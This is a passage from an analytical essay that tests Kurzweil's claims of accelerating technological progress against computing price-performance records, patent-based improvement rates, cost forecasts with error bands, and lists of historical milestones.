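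Most long-run charts also show only the best machine at each date. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an update of Kurzweil's chart, omits everything Intel made in the previous 13 years because other companies' chips were ahead. This is a reasonable way to track the best available hardware, but a series of records can never fall. The chart also moves from general processors to graphics chips and then to chips built for neural networks, so anyone who needs a general processor has had to buy one that falls below the chart's line.

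### The break around 1944

According to Nordhaus's main table, computers became about 2 trillion times as fast as hand calculation between 1850 and 2006. The number of calculations an inflation-adjusted dollar buys rose 7-trillion-fold, and the number an hour's wages buy rose 73-trillion-fold. His abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

Nearly all of this improvement came after the early 1940s. Before the war, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a calculation was then falling by about 0.6 percent a year, a rate he could not distinguish from zero. Using another method, he estimates a gain of around 3 percent a year, close to productivity growth in the whole economy. His data for this period are rough, with some estimates differing by a factor of three, but errors of that size could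 not hide a change as large as the one that followed. His statistical test places the break in the trend in 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

The table expresses his later growth rates as the time costs took to halve. The last column gives the doubling time, at the midpoint of each period, of the curve Kurzweil fitted to 49 machines in 2001.

| Period | Years for cost to halve (Nordhaus) | Years to double (Kurzweil's curve) |
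|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The doubling time shrinks smoothly on Kurzweil's curve, but in Nordhaus's record progress slowed for three decades, sped up sharply around 1985 and then slowed a little. Nordhaus could not explain the slow decades. His figures support Kurzweil's broader point that rapid growth began before the integrated circuit, but they look more like two sudden accelerations than one continuous one.

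### Six records and four curves

A jump and a gradual acceleration can both bend a long record upward on a logarithmic plot. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested which curves fit six measures: data stored per unit of volume, data sent per second, calculations per second, and the same three relative to cost. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punched cards to optical discs, and the transmission data from single cables to optical fibre. All six series include only record-breaking machines.

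The team fitted each series with a flexible curve:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α sets the starting level, β the speed, and λ (lambda), the shape parameter, decides what kind of growth it is. Differentiating the formula gives

y′ = β · y^(1−λ)

which is the growth rule X′ = g · X^φ with φ = 1 − λ. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. A positive λ makes growth slower than exponential, and a negative λ makes it hyperbolic.

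The shape parameter also determines how the doubling time changes. At any moment it equals

0.693 · [1 + λ(α + βt)] / β

so it follows a straight line and changes by 0.693 · λ years per year. Kurzweil's rounded figures show what this can mean. A straight line from a doubling time of three years in 1930 to one year in 2000 corresponds to a λ of about −0.04, and it reaches zero in 2035.

The data points are not fully independent, because when one machine is ahead of the trend, machines from nearby years tend to be ahead too. Treating the points as independent would make a bend look more certain than it is, so Nagy and colleagues allowed the errors to be correlated, with the correlation fading as the years between two machines increased. λ was still significantly below zero for all six measures, and they rejected the plain exponential every time. The dates at which the curves reached infinity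 were too uncertain to be meaningful, and the team pointed out that performance cannot become infinite.

They then compared the hyperbola with other curves that also beat a plain exponential.

| Curve | What happens to the doubling time | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays constant | 4 |
| Two joined exponentials | Changes once, at a date chosen by the fit | 6 |
| Double exponential | Shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, never reaching zero | 5 |
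| Hyperbola | Shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero | 5 |

A curve with more parameters can nearly always fit the data more closely, so the team used a score that penalizes each parameter. The two joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. But the differences were too small to determine which curve is best. The curves almost coincide over the years with data and separate widely only when extended into the future.

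The team had reservations about the joined exponentials despite their good scores, because a growth rate that has changed once may change again. They also tested every curve only on the data used to fit it, which gives weak evidence of how well the curve predicts.

This result supports Kurzweil less than it appears to. The study rules out a single constant doubling time since the nineteenth century, but it doesn't show that the doubling time was still shrinking at the end of the record. Two joined exponentials, a shape that Nordhaus's break in 1944 also suggests, would have a constant doubling time after the join.

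### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi argued, more basically, that the popular versions of Moore's law had never been true. He plotted transistor counts for all of Intel's microprocessors through the late 1990s. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared in the mid-1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. If the count had doubled every 18 months, as many writers claimed, a chip in 2000 would have had about 1.5 billion. The Pentium 4 had 42 million. Moore's two-year version comes much closer, at about 52 million.

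Tuomi also collected studies that adjusted computer prices for quality. By the early 1990s, most of them found that prices fell by 20 to 30 percent a year. Prices falling at those rates halve every 23 to 37 months. Tuomi gives 32 to 45 months, which is how long something growing at those rates takes to double. Both ranges are longer than the 18 months given in popular accounts.

Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The other, a recent purchase, ran a billion instructions per second and cost $2,000. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi was right, these machines could never have existed. If the first cost $3 million, speed per dollar improved about six-million-fold, doubling roughly every year and a half.

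The example is good evidence of enormous progress, and it suggests that the quality-adjusted indexes missed much of the gain in raw calculation. Those indexes cover the whole computer, including parts like the case and the disk drive, which improved more slowly than the processor. But Tuomi denied that progress followed a regular exponential, not that it was fast. Comparing two machines 35 years apart cannot show whether progress was regular in between. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review by an AI safety institute, notes that Kurzweil uses the word "exponential" loosely, which explains much of the disagreement.

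### Kurzweil's formula after 22 years

Kurzweil's 2001 curve is precise enough to test. When Kurzweil plotted the 49 machines on a logarithmic scale, they formed "another exponential curve" instead of a straight line. The formula he fitted to them, with C as the number of calculations per second per $1,000, is

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula has the same form as the double exponential that Nagy's team tested ten years later. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* kept the formula unchanged in 2005.

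| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.91 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.88 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.66 |

Kurzweil concluded from this curve that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. The main text of the 2005 book does not quite follow the curve. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the book's argument as saying that $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, several years later than on the curve, and 10^26 by the mid-2040s, earlier than on the curve. Price-performance would have to double about every five months between those dates.

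The forecast for 2023 was far too high. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that the last record machine listed in the appendix to Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is two orders of magnitude below the forecast. The list runs from Konrad Zuse's Z2 in 1939 to Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip, in 2023. Kurzweil puts the Google chip at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 per $1,000. The forecast formula gives about 80 times that figure for 2023 and reaches the chip's level in 2017.

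The size of the gap depends partly on how it is measured. US prices rose by about 70 percent between 2001 and 2023, so if the forecast was in 2001 dollars, the shortfall is closer to 50-fold. The chip's price is also uncertain, because Google rents it out instead of selling it. Kurzweil's figure implies a price of about $3,000 at the chip's top speed of 393 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, and other estimates go up to $6,000. Graphics cards, which have retail prices, give a range of results.

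| Hardware on sale in 2023 | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Forecast too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, 32-bit | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135 |
| Google TPU v5e, Kurzweil's figure | 1.3 × 10^14 | 80 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 26 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 8.3 × 10^14 | 13 |

The forecast is more than ten times too high even by the most favorable method, which excludes the cost of the rest of the computer.

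Kurzweil's forecast values from 2000 onward assume neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Without that factor, the forecast for ordinary calculations in 2023 is about 10^14, almost exactly what the AMD card delivers. The forecast may therefore have failed because neural-network calculations didn't become 100 times cheaper. On the Nvidia card, 8-bit calculations are only 8 to 16 times cheaper than 32-bit ones. However, this explanation doesn't fit Kurzweil's formula well, because he fitted it to ordinary twentieth-century computers and the curve has no jump in 2000 to reflect cheaper calculations.

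Kurzweil described the record as a double exponential in 2001 and 2005, but in 2024 he presented it as a plain exponential, drawn as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The average doubling time between his first and last figures depends slightly on the 1939 figure for the Z2, which circulates in two versions. A value of about 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar implies 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 19 months, while about 0.0000007 implies 57 doublings, or one every 18 months. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier estimated a similar rate of a tenfold gain every 5.6 years, or a doubling every 20 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*.

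An average over 84 years cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down during that time, but the formula provides a rough check. If its value for 2001 was about right, reaching Kurzweil's 2023 figure took 15 doublings in 22 years, or one every 18 months. Under the formula's double exponential, the doubling time should have fallen from 14 months to 11 over that period, but it seems to have lengthened.

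For 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, the formula gives about 2 × 10^24 calculations per second per $1,000. Starting from Kurzweil's 2023 figure, a doubling every 18 months gives about 3 × 10^18, nearly a million times less. *Halfway to the Singularity* forecasts even less, most likely 10^15 to 10^16. That would allow only three to six doublings in 22 years, a much sharper slowdown than the record so far supports. The paper also notes that Kurzweil's 2024 book makes no numerical forecast of price-performance.

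### The case for expecting a recovery

Some readers of Kurzweil's chart still defend the double exponential. Measurements of recent chips typically show price-performance doubling every two to three years, but the defenders reply that these measurements cover only graphics chips, a single paradigm in the flattening part of its S-curve. They expect a new paradigm to bring growth back to the long-run trend. They also argue that a ten-year forecast based on a plain exponential would have been too low at any point in the past century. Between 2023 and 2030, a plain exponential gives roughly a tenfold gain, while the defenders' curve gives closer to a thousandfold.

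The claim about past forecasts is wrong for at least two decades. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing halved every 1.9 years between 1965 and 1975. At that rate, costs would have fallen about 38-fold from 1975 to 1985, but they fell only about 9-fold. A forecaster who assumed growth would continue at the 2001 rate from Kurzweil's formula would have overshot Kurzweil's 2023 figure about twelvefold.

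A double exponential with different constants can still pass close to the graphics cards of 2023, and one such fit has a doubling time of about 11 months in that year. This agreement is not a test, because a curve can always be adjusted to include the latest point. The 2001 formula is better evidence because Kurzweil chose its constants 22 years before the result was known.

Another part of the defence is that chips could become cheaper without becoming faster if demand for AI leads to mass production and stronger competition. In the financial year ending January 2024, Nvidia made an operating profit of about $33 billion on revenue of about $61 billion. If it had cut prices until the profit disappeared, its customers would have received about 2.2 times as much computing per dollar. That is a little over one doubling, and it can happen only once. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, made an operating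 profit of $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023, so it had almost no room to cut prices. Larger production runs could also reduce manufacturing costs, but a thousandfold gain in seven years requires ten doublings.

Supporters suggest that the new paradigm could be optical computing or spintronics, which would represent bits with the spin of electrons. In 2023, neither offered cheaper general-purpose calculation than silicon chips.

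### Price, precision and energy in AI chips

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, examined the more recent record, including new types of chip and cloud computing (renting computers over the Internet). They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. The typical doubling time of two to three years for recent chips amounts to a gain of 26 to 41 percent a year. That is fast compared with most industries, but less than half the speed that Kurzweil's formula gives for the same years.

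Lower precision adds to this rate for a while. On the RTX 4090, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed. Designers can repeat this step only a few times, because three more halvings reach a single bit. A chart that follows the best figure at any precision therefore mixes lasting improvements in hardware with a gain that runs out. In his talks, Kurzweil has cited a later Nvidia chip at about half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, nearly four times the figure for the Google chip. Without knowing the precision used for each figure, nobody can tell how much of that increase comes from better hardware.

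The chip that is cheapest to buy may not be the cheapest to run, so energy use is a separate measure. The table compares the RTX 4090, a gaming card, with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, on 8-bit calculations that don't skip zeros.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate price | $1,600 | $30,600 |
| Calculations per second | 661 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Per $1,000 of purchase price | 4.1 × 10^14 | 6.5 × 10^13 |
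| Rated power | 450 watts | 700 watts |
| Per watt | 1.5 trillion | 2.8 trillion |

The gaming card performs six times as many calculations per dollar as the H100, but the H100 performs almost twice as many per watt. AI companies pay the higher price partly because the H100 has more memory and faster connections to other chips, neither of which appears in a count of calculations per second.

Electricity also limits how much cheaper chips can reduce the cost of computing. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of continuous use at full power costs about $2,500 for the H100, or 8 percent of its price. For the RTX 4090 it costs about $1,600, as much as the card itself. Even if the card were free, the total cost of buying and running it for four years would only halve. Any further saving would have to come from cheaper electricity or from chips that do more computation per watt.

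## Whether other technologies improve in the same way

Kurzweil first applied the law of accelerating returns to all technology and later mainly to information technology. MIRI's review quotes *The Singularity Is Near* as claiming that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil named only two measures, writing that any information technology follows precise exponentials in price-performance and capacity.

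### Rates estimated from patents

Engineers have good long-run performance records for only a few dozen technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate how fast the rest improve.

They started with about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, each filed under both an American and an international classification. Every pairing of an American class with an international one was a candidate technology. They discarded pairings with fewer than 100 patents or fewer than expected by chance. Image projectors and electrical switchboards, for example, shared two patents, while about nine were expected by chance. The remaining 1,757 technologies cover 97 percent of the patents.

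The team then measured how central each patent is in the network of citations, meaning how often it lies on a chain of citations that connects other patents. In 30 technologies with known improvement rates, higher average centrality went with faster improvement. Apart from a small correction, the fitted formula is

k = exp(6.22X − 4.97)

where X is the average centrality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is the yearly improvement rate. Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the rate by about 1.9. Performance grows as e^(kt), so the gain over 30 years is e^(30k).

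| Technology | Yearly rate | Doubling time | Gain over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment (slowest) | 1.9% | 36 years | 1.8-fold |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years | 8-fold |
| Moulding and heat treatment of plastics | 11.4% | 6 years | 31-fold |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5 years | 54-fold |
| Integrated circuits | 36.5% | 1.9 years | 57,000-fold |
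| Client-server network software (fastest) | 228.8% | 4 months | 6 × 10^29-fold |

Plastics moulding is close to typical, since more than 60 percent of the technologies improve by less than 12.5 percent a year. Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies, or 11 percent, improve faster than integrated circuits. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications, and the 20 fastest all involve software.

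The last row of the table is hard to believe. The formula gives its highest rates to software, where there is the least evidence to check them because researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The formula also assigns some improvement to every technology, including any that have stalled, because an exponential function is always positive.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost or price records for 66 technologies and found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of them, including petrol, crude oil and maize. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much as it had in 1890, and electricity from new American nuclear plants had become two or three times as expensive. Solar modules, by contrast, fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

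The same records give some support to Kurzweil's narrower claim. The five fastest improvers were DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes, all of which read, store, process or transmit information. Their costs fell at continuous rates of 36 to 84 percent a year. Polyester fibre came sixth, at 12 percent.

Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents in a technology, a rough measure of research effort, explained only about 2 percent of the variation in improvement rates. This offers little support for Kurzweil's premise that more resources speed up progress, although a comparison between technologies cannot show how extra money would affect any one of them.

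### Information technologies that slowed

A technology can improve quickly on average without improving steadily. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004. *The Singularity Is Near*, published a year later, showed them rising exponentially until 2016, because Kurzweil had used an industry projection from 2002. MIRI notes that Kurzweil knows about the stall and usually emphasizes computations per dollar instead. This is reasonable, since few buyers care how a computer achieves its speed. Manufacturers kept adding transistors after 2004 by putting several processor cores on each chip.

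Memory is a harder case for Kurzweil because its improvement slowed on the measures named in *How to Create a Mind*. For about 20 years, makers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, doubled the capacity of a chip every 18 months on average. From 1998 the doubling took two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it took four. The amount of DRAM a dollar buys also began to grow more slowly. The price of SRAM, a faster type of memory, fell much more quickly in the 1980s than afterwards.

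A trend can break for reasons unrelated to the technology, as happened with hard disks. The cost of storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat for the rest of the period MIRI examined. Companies that had planned on ever cheaper storage struggled to provide services at the prices they had expected to charge.

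Singh and colleagues defend the exponential by arguing that S-curves describe single components or companies, while the best performance available in a whole field follows a noisy exponential over the long run. Clock speed fits this argument because it is one feature of one component, but the slowdown in memory per dollar fits less easily. That slowdown could still prove temporary, but a forecaster who assumes every slowdown is temporary will never recognize the end of a trend.

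### How well old trends predicted later costs

Forecasters can test a formula for a trend by fitting it to the data available at some past date, then comparing its predictions for later years with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses this method to compare six formulas for falling costs across 62 technologies, with records covering 10 to 39 years. The formulas include Moore's law in its general form, where cost depends on time, and Wright's law, where cost depends on cumulative production.

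Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. A more complex formula that combined the two matched past data well but predicted so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison. The two laws performed similarly because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes them equivalent. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors also tend to be in the same direction and of similar size.

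Whether costs fall with production experience or with time matters for Kurzweil's argument, because under Wright's law progress slows when demand does. Nagy and colleagues had few examples of falling production to help them separate the two effects. The Second World War provided a better test, because governments suddenly ordered enormous quantities of weapons and equipment. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lafond and others, which attributed the fall in the cost of military products during the war about equally to growing production experience and to a trend over time.

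Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve faster than others but follow the same kind of curve. Even beer production has improved roughly exponentially, though much more slowly. Kurzweil is right that exponential improvement is common. But the tests covered a few decades at most, and errors grew with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, the team predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

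### A forecast with its error band

Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors grow in this way. They treated progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a bad year raises all later costs. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost. In that method a bad year has no lasting effect, so long-range forecasts look more certain than they should.

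If the shocks are independent and have a typical size K, the squared error of a forecast τ years ahead averages about

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that is repeated every year and eventually dominates.

Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for the 53 technologies that had clearly improved. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they adjusted the model to carry part of each shock into the next year. There was also some sign that progress beyond 11 years was slower than the trend implied.

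Their forecast for solar modules uses a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and 33 past changes. After τ years, the middle forecast in 2013 dollars is 0.82 · e^(−0.10τ). With the adjustment for runs of good and bad years, the squared standard deviation of the logarithm of price is

s² = 0.0161 · [2.62 · (τ + τ²/33) − 1.26]

For 2030, τ is 17, which gives an s of about 1.03. Two standard deviations correspond to multiplying or dividing the price by e^2.06, or about 8. The middle forecast is $0.15, so the 95 percent range runs from about $0.02 to $1.18.

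| Year | Middle forecast per watt | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04 to $1.25 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The middle forecast falls by four fifths between 2014 and 2030, but the top of the range hardly changes. Farmer and Lafond estimate about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

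Prices have fallen faster than the middle forecast. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly $0.10 per watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. The middle forecast for that year was $0.27, and the bottom of the 95 percent range was $0.06. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes similar errors in forecasts for six energy technologies. Expert opinion, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to predict smaller cost reductions than occurred.

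Trend forecasts can therefore err in either direction, so a range is more useful than a single line, but the range soon becomes very wide. For 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for the Singularity, the same formula gives a range from about a tenth of a cent to 86 cents per watt, and 2045 is 12 years beyond the longest forecasts that Farmer and Lafond tested.

Fast-moving technologies are even harder to forecast, because yearly shocks tend to be larger where the drift is larger. DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a typical shock of 0.83, so an ordinary bad year could wipe out nearly all of that year's expected progress. Kurzweil's forecasts depend most on these rapid trends, which have the widest error bands.

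### Choosing what to plot

All of these tests need a quantity with a stable unit, such as dollars per watt. Many technologies have no agreed measure of performance, and an analyst who has to invent one can influence the shape of the curve.

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, faced this problem with more than 120 infantry weapons from the past eight centuries, from bows to assault rifles. Projectile energy follows no regular trend. By their figures for mass and speed, a musket ball of 1722 carried about 30 times the energy of a longbow arrow of 1180, but a rifle bullet of 2008 carried half as much as the musket ball. From 1722 to 2008, the maximum rate of fire rose from 3 shots a minute to 700.

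Kott and colleagues then multiplied four properties together, each raised to an adjustable exponent, and searched for the combination that best followed a smooth curve over time. The resulting index grew faster than exponentially. They call it a "figure of regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance. Because they selected the index for its smoothness, that smoothness is not evidence that weapons improved smoothly.

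### Milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet

The widest version of Kurzweil's law covers the whole history of life and technology, which has no price or speed to plot, so its main evidence is lists of turning points. In 2002 Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, merged lists from 13 sources into 28 milestones, most of them clusters of events, beginning with the Big Bang and ending with the Internet. Kurzweil plotted the data in several ways in *The Singularity Is Near* and took the shrinking gaps between milestones as evidence of acceleration toward the Singularity.

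Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains how he reached the opposite conclusion. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

complexity added = importance / years until the next milestone

In his units, importance is about 1, so a milestone followed by a 45-year gap adds 1/45, or 0.022. The complexity added is therefore just the inverse of the gap between two dates. The calculation also assumes that the Internet is exactly as important as the origin of life.

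Modis plotted these values against milestone number, from 1 to 27, instead of against time. (The 28th milestone had no value yet because the next one had not happened.) An S-curve and an exponential fitted about equally well except at the last point, where the exponential was too high. The two curves gave very different dates for the next milestones.

| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
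| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis reported in 2024 that none of the five milestones in the last column had appeared, and concluded that the S-curve was right and that change would soon slow.

However, the failed dates do not follow from Kurzweil's version of acceleration. In the last column, each gap is 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have to occur by about the end of 2021. When gaps shrink exponentially with each milestone, the rate of change grows hyperbolically over time and becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil claims that the rate doubles every decade, which never makes it infinite. Modis had made a similar unjustified inference in 2012, when he wrote that the exponential pattern requires more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. If the rate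 doubled every decade, 2025 would bring only about 40 percent as many milestones as that century did.

Kurzweil's version still fits Modis's list poorly. If the twentieth century had two milestones of this size, one for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor together and the other for the Internet, a rate that doubled every decade would have produced about nine more between 2000 and 2025. Kurzweil could also count smaller changes, such as the spread of mobile phones, but the rate of acceleration would then depend on how small an event can be and still make the list.

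In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) adds the emergence of AI in 2023 to his list of milestones and treats it as comparable to the Internet. It came ten years before the date predicted from the S-curve and fourteen years after the date predicted from the exponential. He fitted a new curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, and it puts the next one around 2050 to 2052. The first curve's midpoint was at the Internet, then the latest milestone, and the new curve's midpoint falls between the Internet and AI. The supposed peak of change has therefore moved later as time has passed, much as Kurzweil's "knee" does.

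The disagreement rests on very little data. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same milestones can fit either the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity. The latest gap between milestones distinguishes the two readings, but its length depends on which recent event one chooses to include.

Sandberg's objection, that people record and notice recent events more than old ones, applies to both readings. Selection alone could produce the rate Modis found. A historian could choose a first event 13.8 billion years ago, then divide the distance from the present by 2.1 to choose each later event. After 27 steps, the historian would be about 25 years from the present and have a list of 28 milestones whose gaps shrink at that rate. The same procedure in 1900 would have put the most closely spaced events in the late nineteenth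 century.

Combining many lists removes the quirks of individual authors but not a bias they all share. For the 2025 study, Modis used lists from the astronomer Carl Sagan and the biochemist Paul Boyer, one he wrote with a colleague, and one generated by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. His error estimates cover the spread of dates within each cluster but not any systematic bias in what people choose to list.

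Using a measurable quantity avoids this problem, though it doesn't make long extrapolations safe. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) measures the complexity of organisms by the length of their functional, non-repeated DNA. The points lie near a straight line when this length is plotted on a logarithmic scale against the time when each major group originated, and complexity doubles every 376 million years. Sharov and Gordon see signs that growth is slightly faster than exponential, but with far less acceleration than the shrinking gaps in the lists of milestones suggest.

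Sharov and Gordon then extended the line back to a single pair of DNA letters, which gave a date of 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth, so they concluded that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth later. A simpler explanation is that complexity grew faster at first, before competition between organisms became intense. They reject this because they think early life, without efficient ways to copy genes, must have evolved more slowly. The line cannot settle the question because it is based on organisms whose genomes scientists can examine, and no genomes survive from the early ancestors in dispute.

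## How long growth could continue

Records of past improvement cannot show when it will end. Kurzweil expects it to last because he thinks a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one levels off. His argument holds only if the S-curves of successive paradigms can add up to an exponential, and if engineers can keep finding new paradigms that somebody will pay for.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

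The table shows three methods of doing the same job, each following an S-curve with a steepness (α) of 0.4. Each successive method has a ceiling 100 times higher and a midpoint 20 years later than the one before.

| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 20 | 98 | 180 | 6 | 180 |
| 30 | 100 | 5,000 | 335 | 5,000 |
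| 40 | 100 | 9,820 | 17,986 | 17,986 |
| 50 | 100 | 9,997 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 60 | 100 | 10,000 | 982,014 | 982,014 |

Every method levels off, but up to year 50 the performance of the best one available grows 100-fold every 20 years, which is a doubling every three years. Decades with a 28-fold gain alternate with decades with a 3.6-fold gain, which would look like ripples on a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Growth stops after year 50 because there is no fourth method.

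The successor also needs funding while it is still worse than the method it will replace. In year 10, the second method performs about one-fifteenth as well as the first, and it takes another eight years to catch up.

If each successor raises the ceiling by a factor R and arrives D years after the last, the average doubling time is D · log 2 / log R. It stays constant only if D changes in proportion to log R. The next table shows the doubling time, in years, when it doesn't.

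| Succession | 100-fold every 20 years | Gain halves each time | Wait grows by 10 years each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 3.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

In the last two columns, every paradigm is followed by another, but growth is still slower than exponential. A next paradigm is therefore not enough to support Kurzweil's forecast.

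Computing's five paradigms form a very uneven sequence. The estimates below use Kurzweil's fitted curve up to 1970, his figure for the 2023 Google chip, and approximate dates for each change of paradigm.

| Paradigm | Years in the lead | Gain per $1,000 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | 1900–40 | 6,000-fold | 13 |
| Relays | 1940–45 | 4-fold | 2 |
| Vacuum tubes | 1945–60 | 125-fold | 7 |
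| Transistors | 1960–70 | 40-fold | 5 |
| Integrated circuits | 1970–2023 | 100-billion-fold | 36 |

The first row probably overstates progress, since Nordhaus found almost none before the Second World War. Integrated circuits account for more than half of the doublings, and computing has not changed paradigm since about 1970. The record therefore gives little evidence of how smoothly the industry would replace a technology it now depends on completely.

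Integrated circuits lasted so long partly because engineers kept changing what was inside them. For about 30 years, engineers followed scaling rules that Robert Dennard's team at IBM published in 1974. Cutting each side of a transistor by 30 percent halves its area, and under Dennard's rules the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Leakage of current eventually meant that this heat no longer stayed constant as transistors shrank, and manufacturers switched to several processor cores per chip. That switch could be called a new paradigm or a repair to the old one, so the theory can't be used to predict when the next paradigm is due.

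### The sixth paradigm

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would die "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits were the obvious successor. His main example was carbon nanotubes. By his estimate, nanotube circuits filling one cubic inch would have a million times the computing power of a person's brain. He also listed three-dimensional silicon, optical, DNA and quantum computing.

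Silicon chips were still in use after the deadline. According to TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, plans to mass-produce a "1.4 nm" generation in 2028. Such names no longer give the size of any part of the transistor. Nanotube computers remain laboratory devices.

Chipmakers did start building in three dimensions, first in memory. Flash memory chips, which store data in phones and solid-state drives, now have hundreds of layers. Manufacturers deposit the layers one after another and then etch holes through many at once, so the layers share some of the most expensive steps. AI processors sit beside stacks of DRAM chips, which supply data faster than separate memory modules could. Connecting chips this closely, called advanced packaging, has become a large business. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC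 announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026) reports that the investment will pay for packaging as well as chipmaking.

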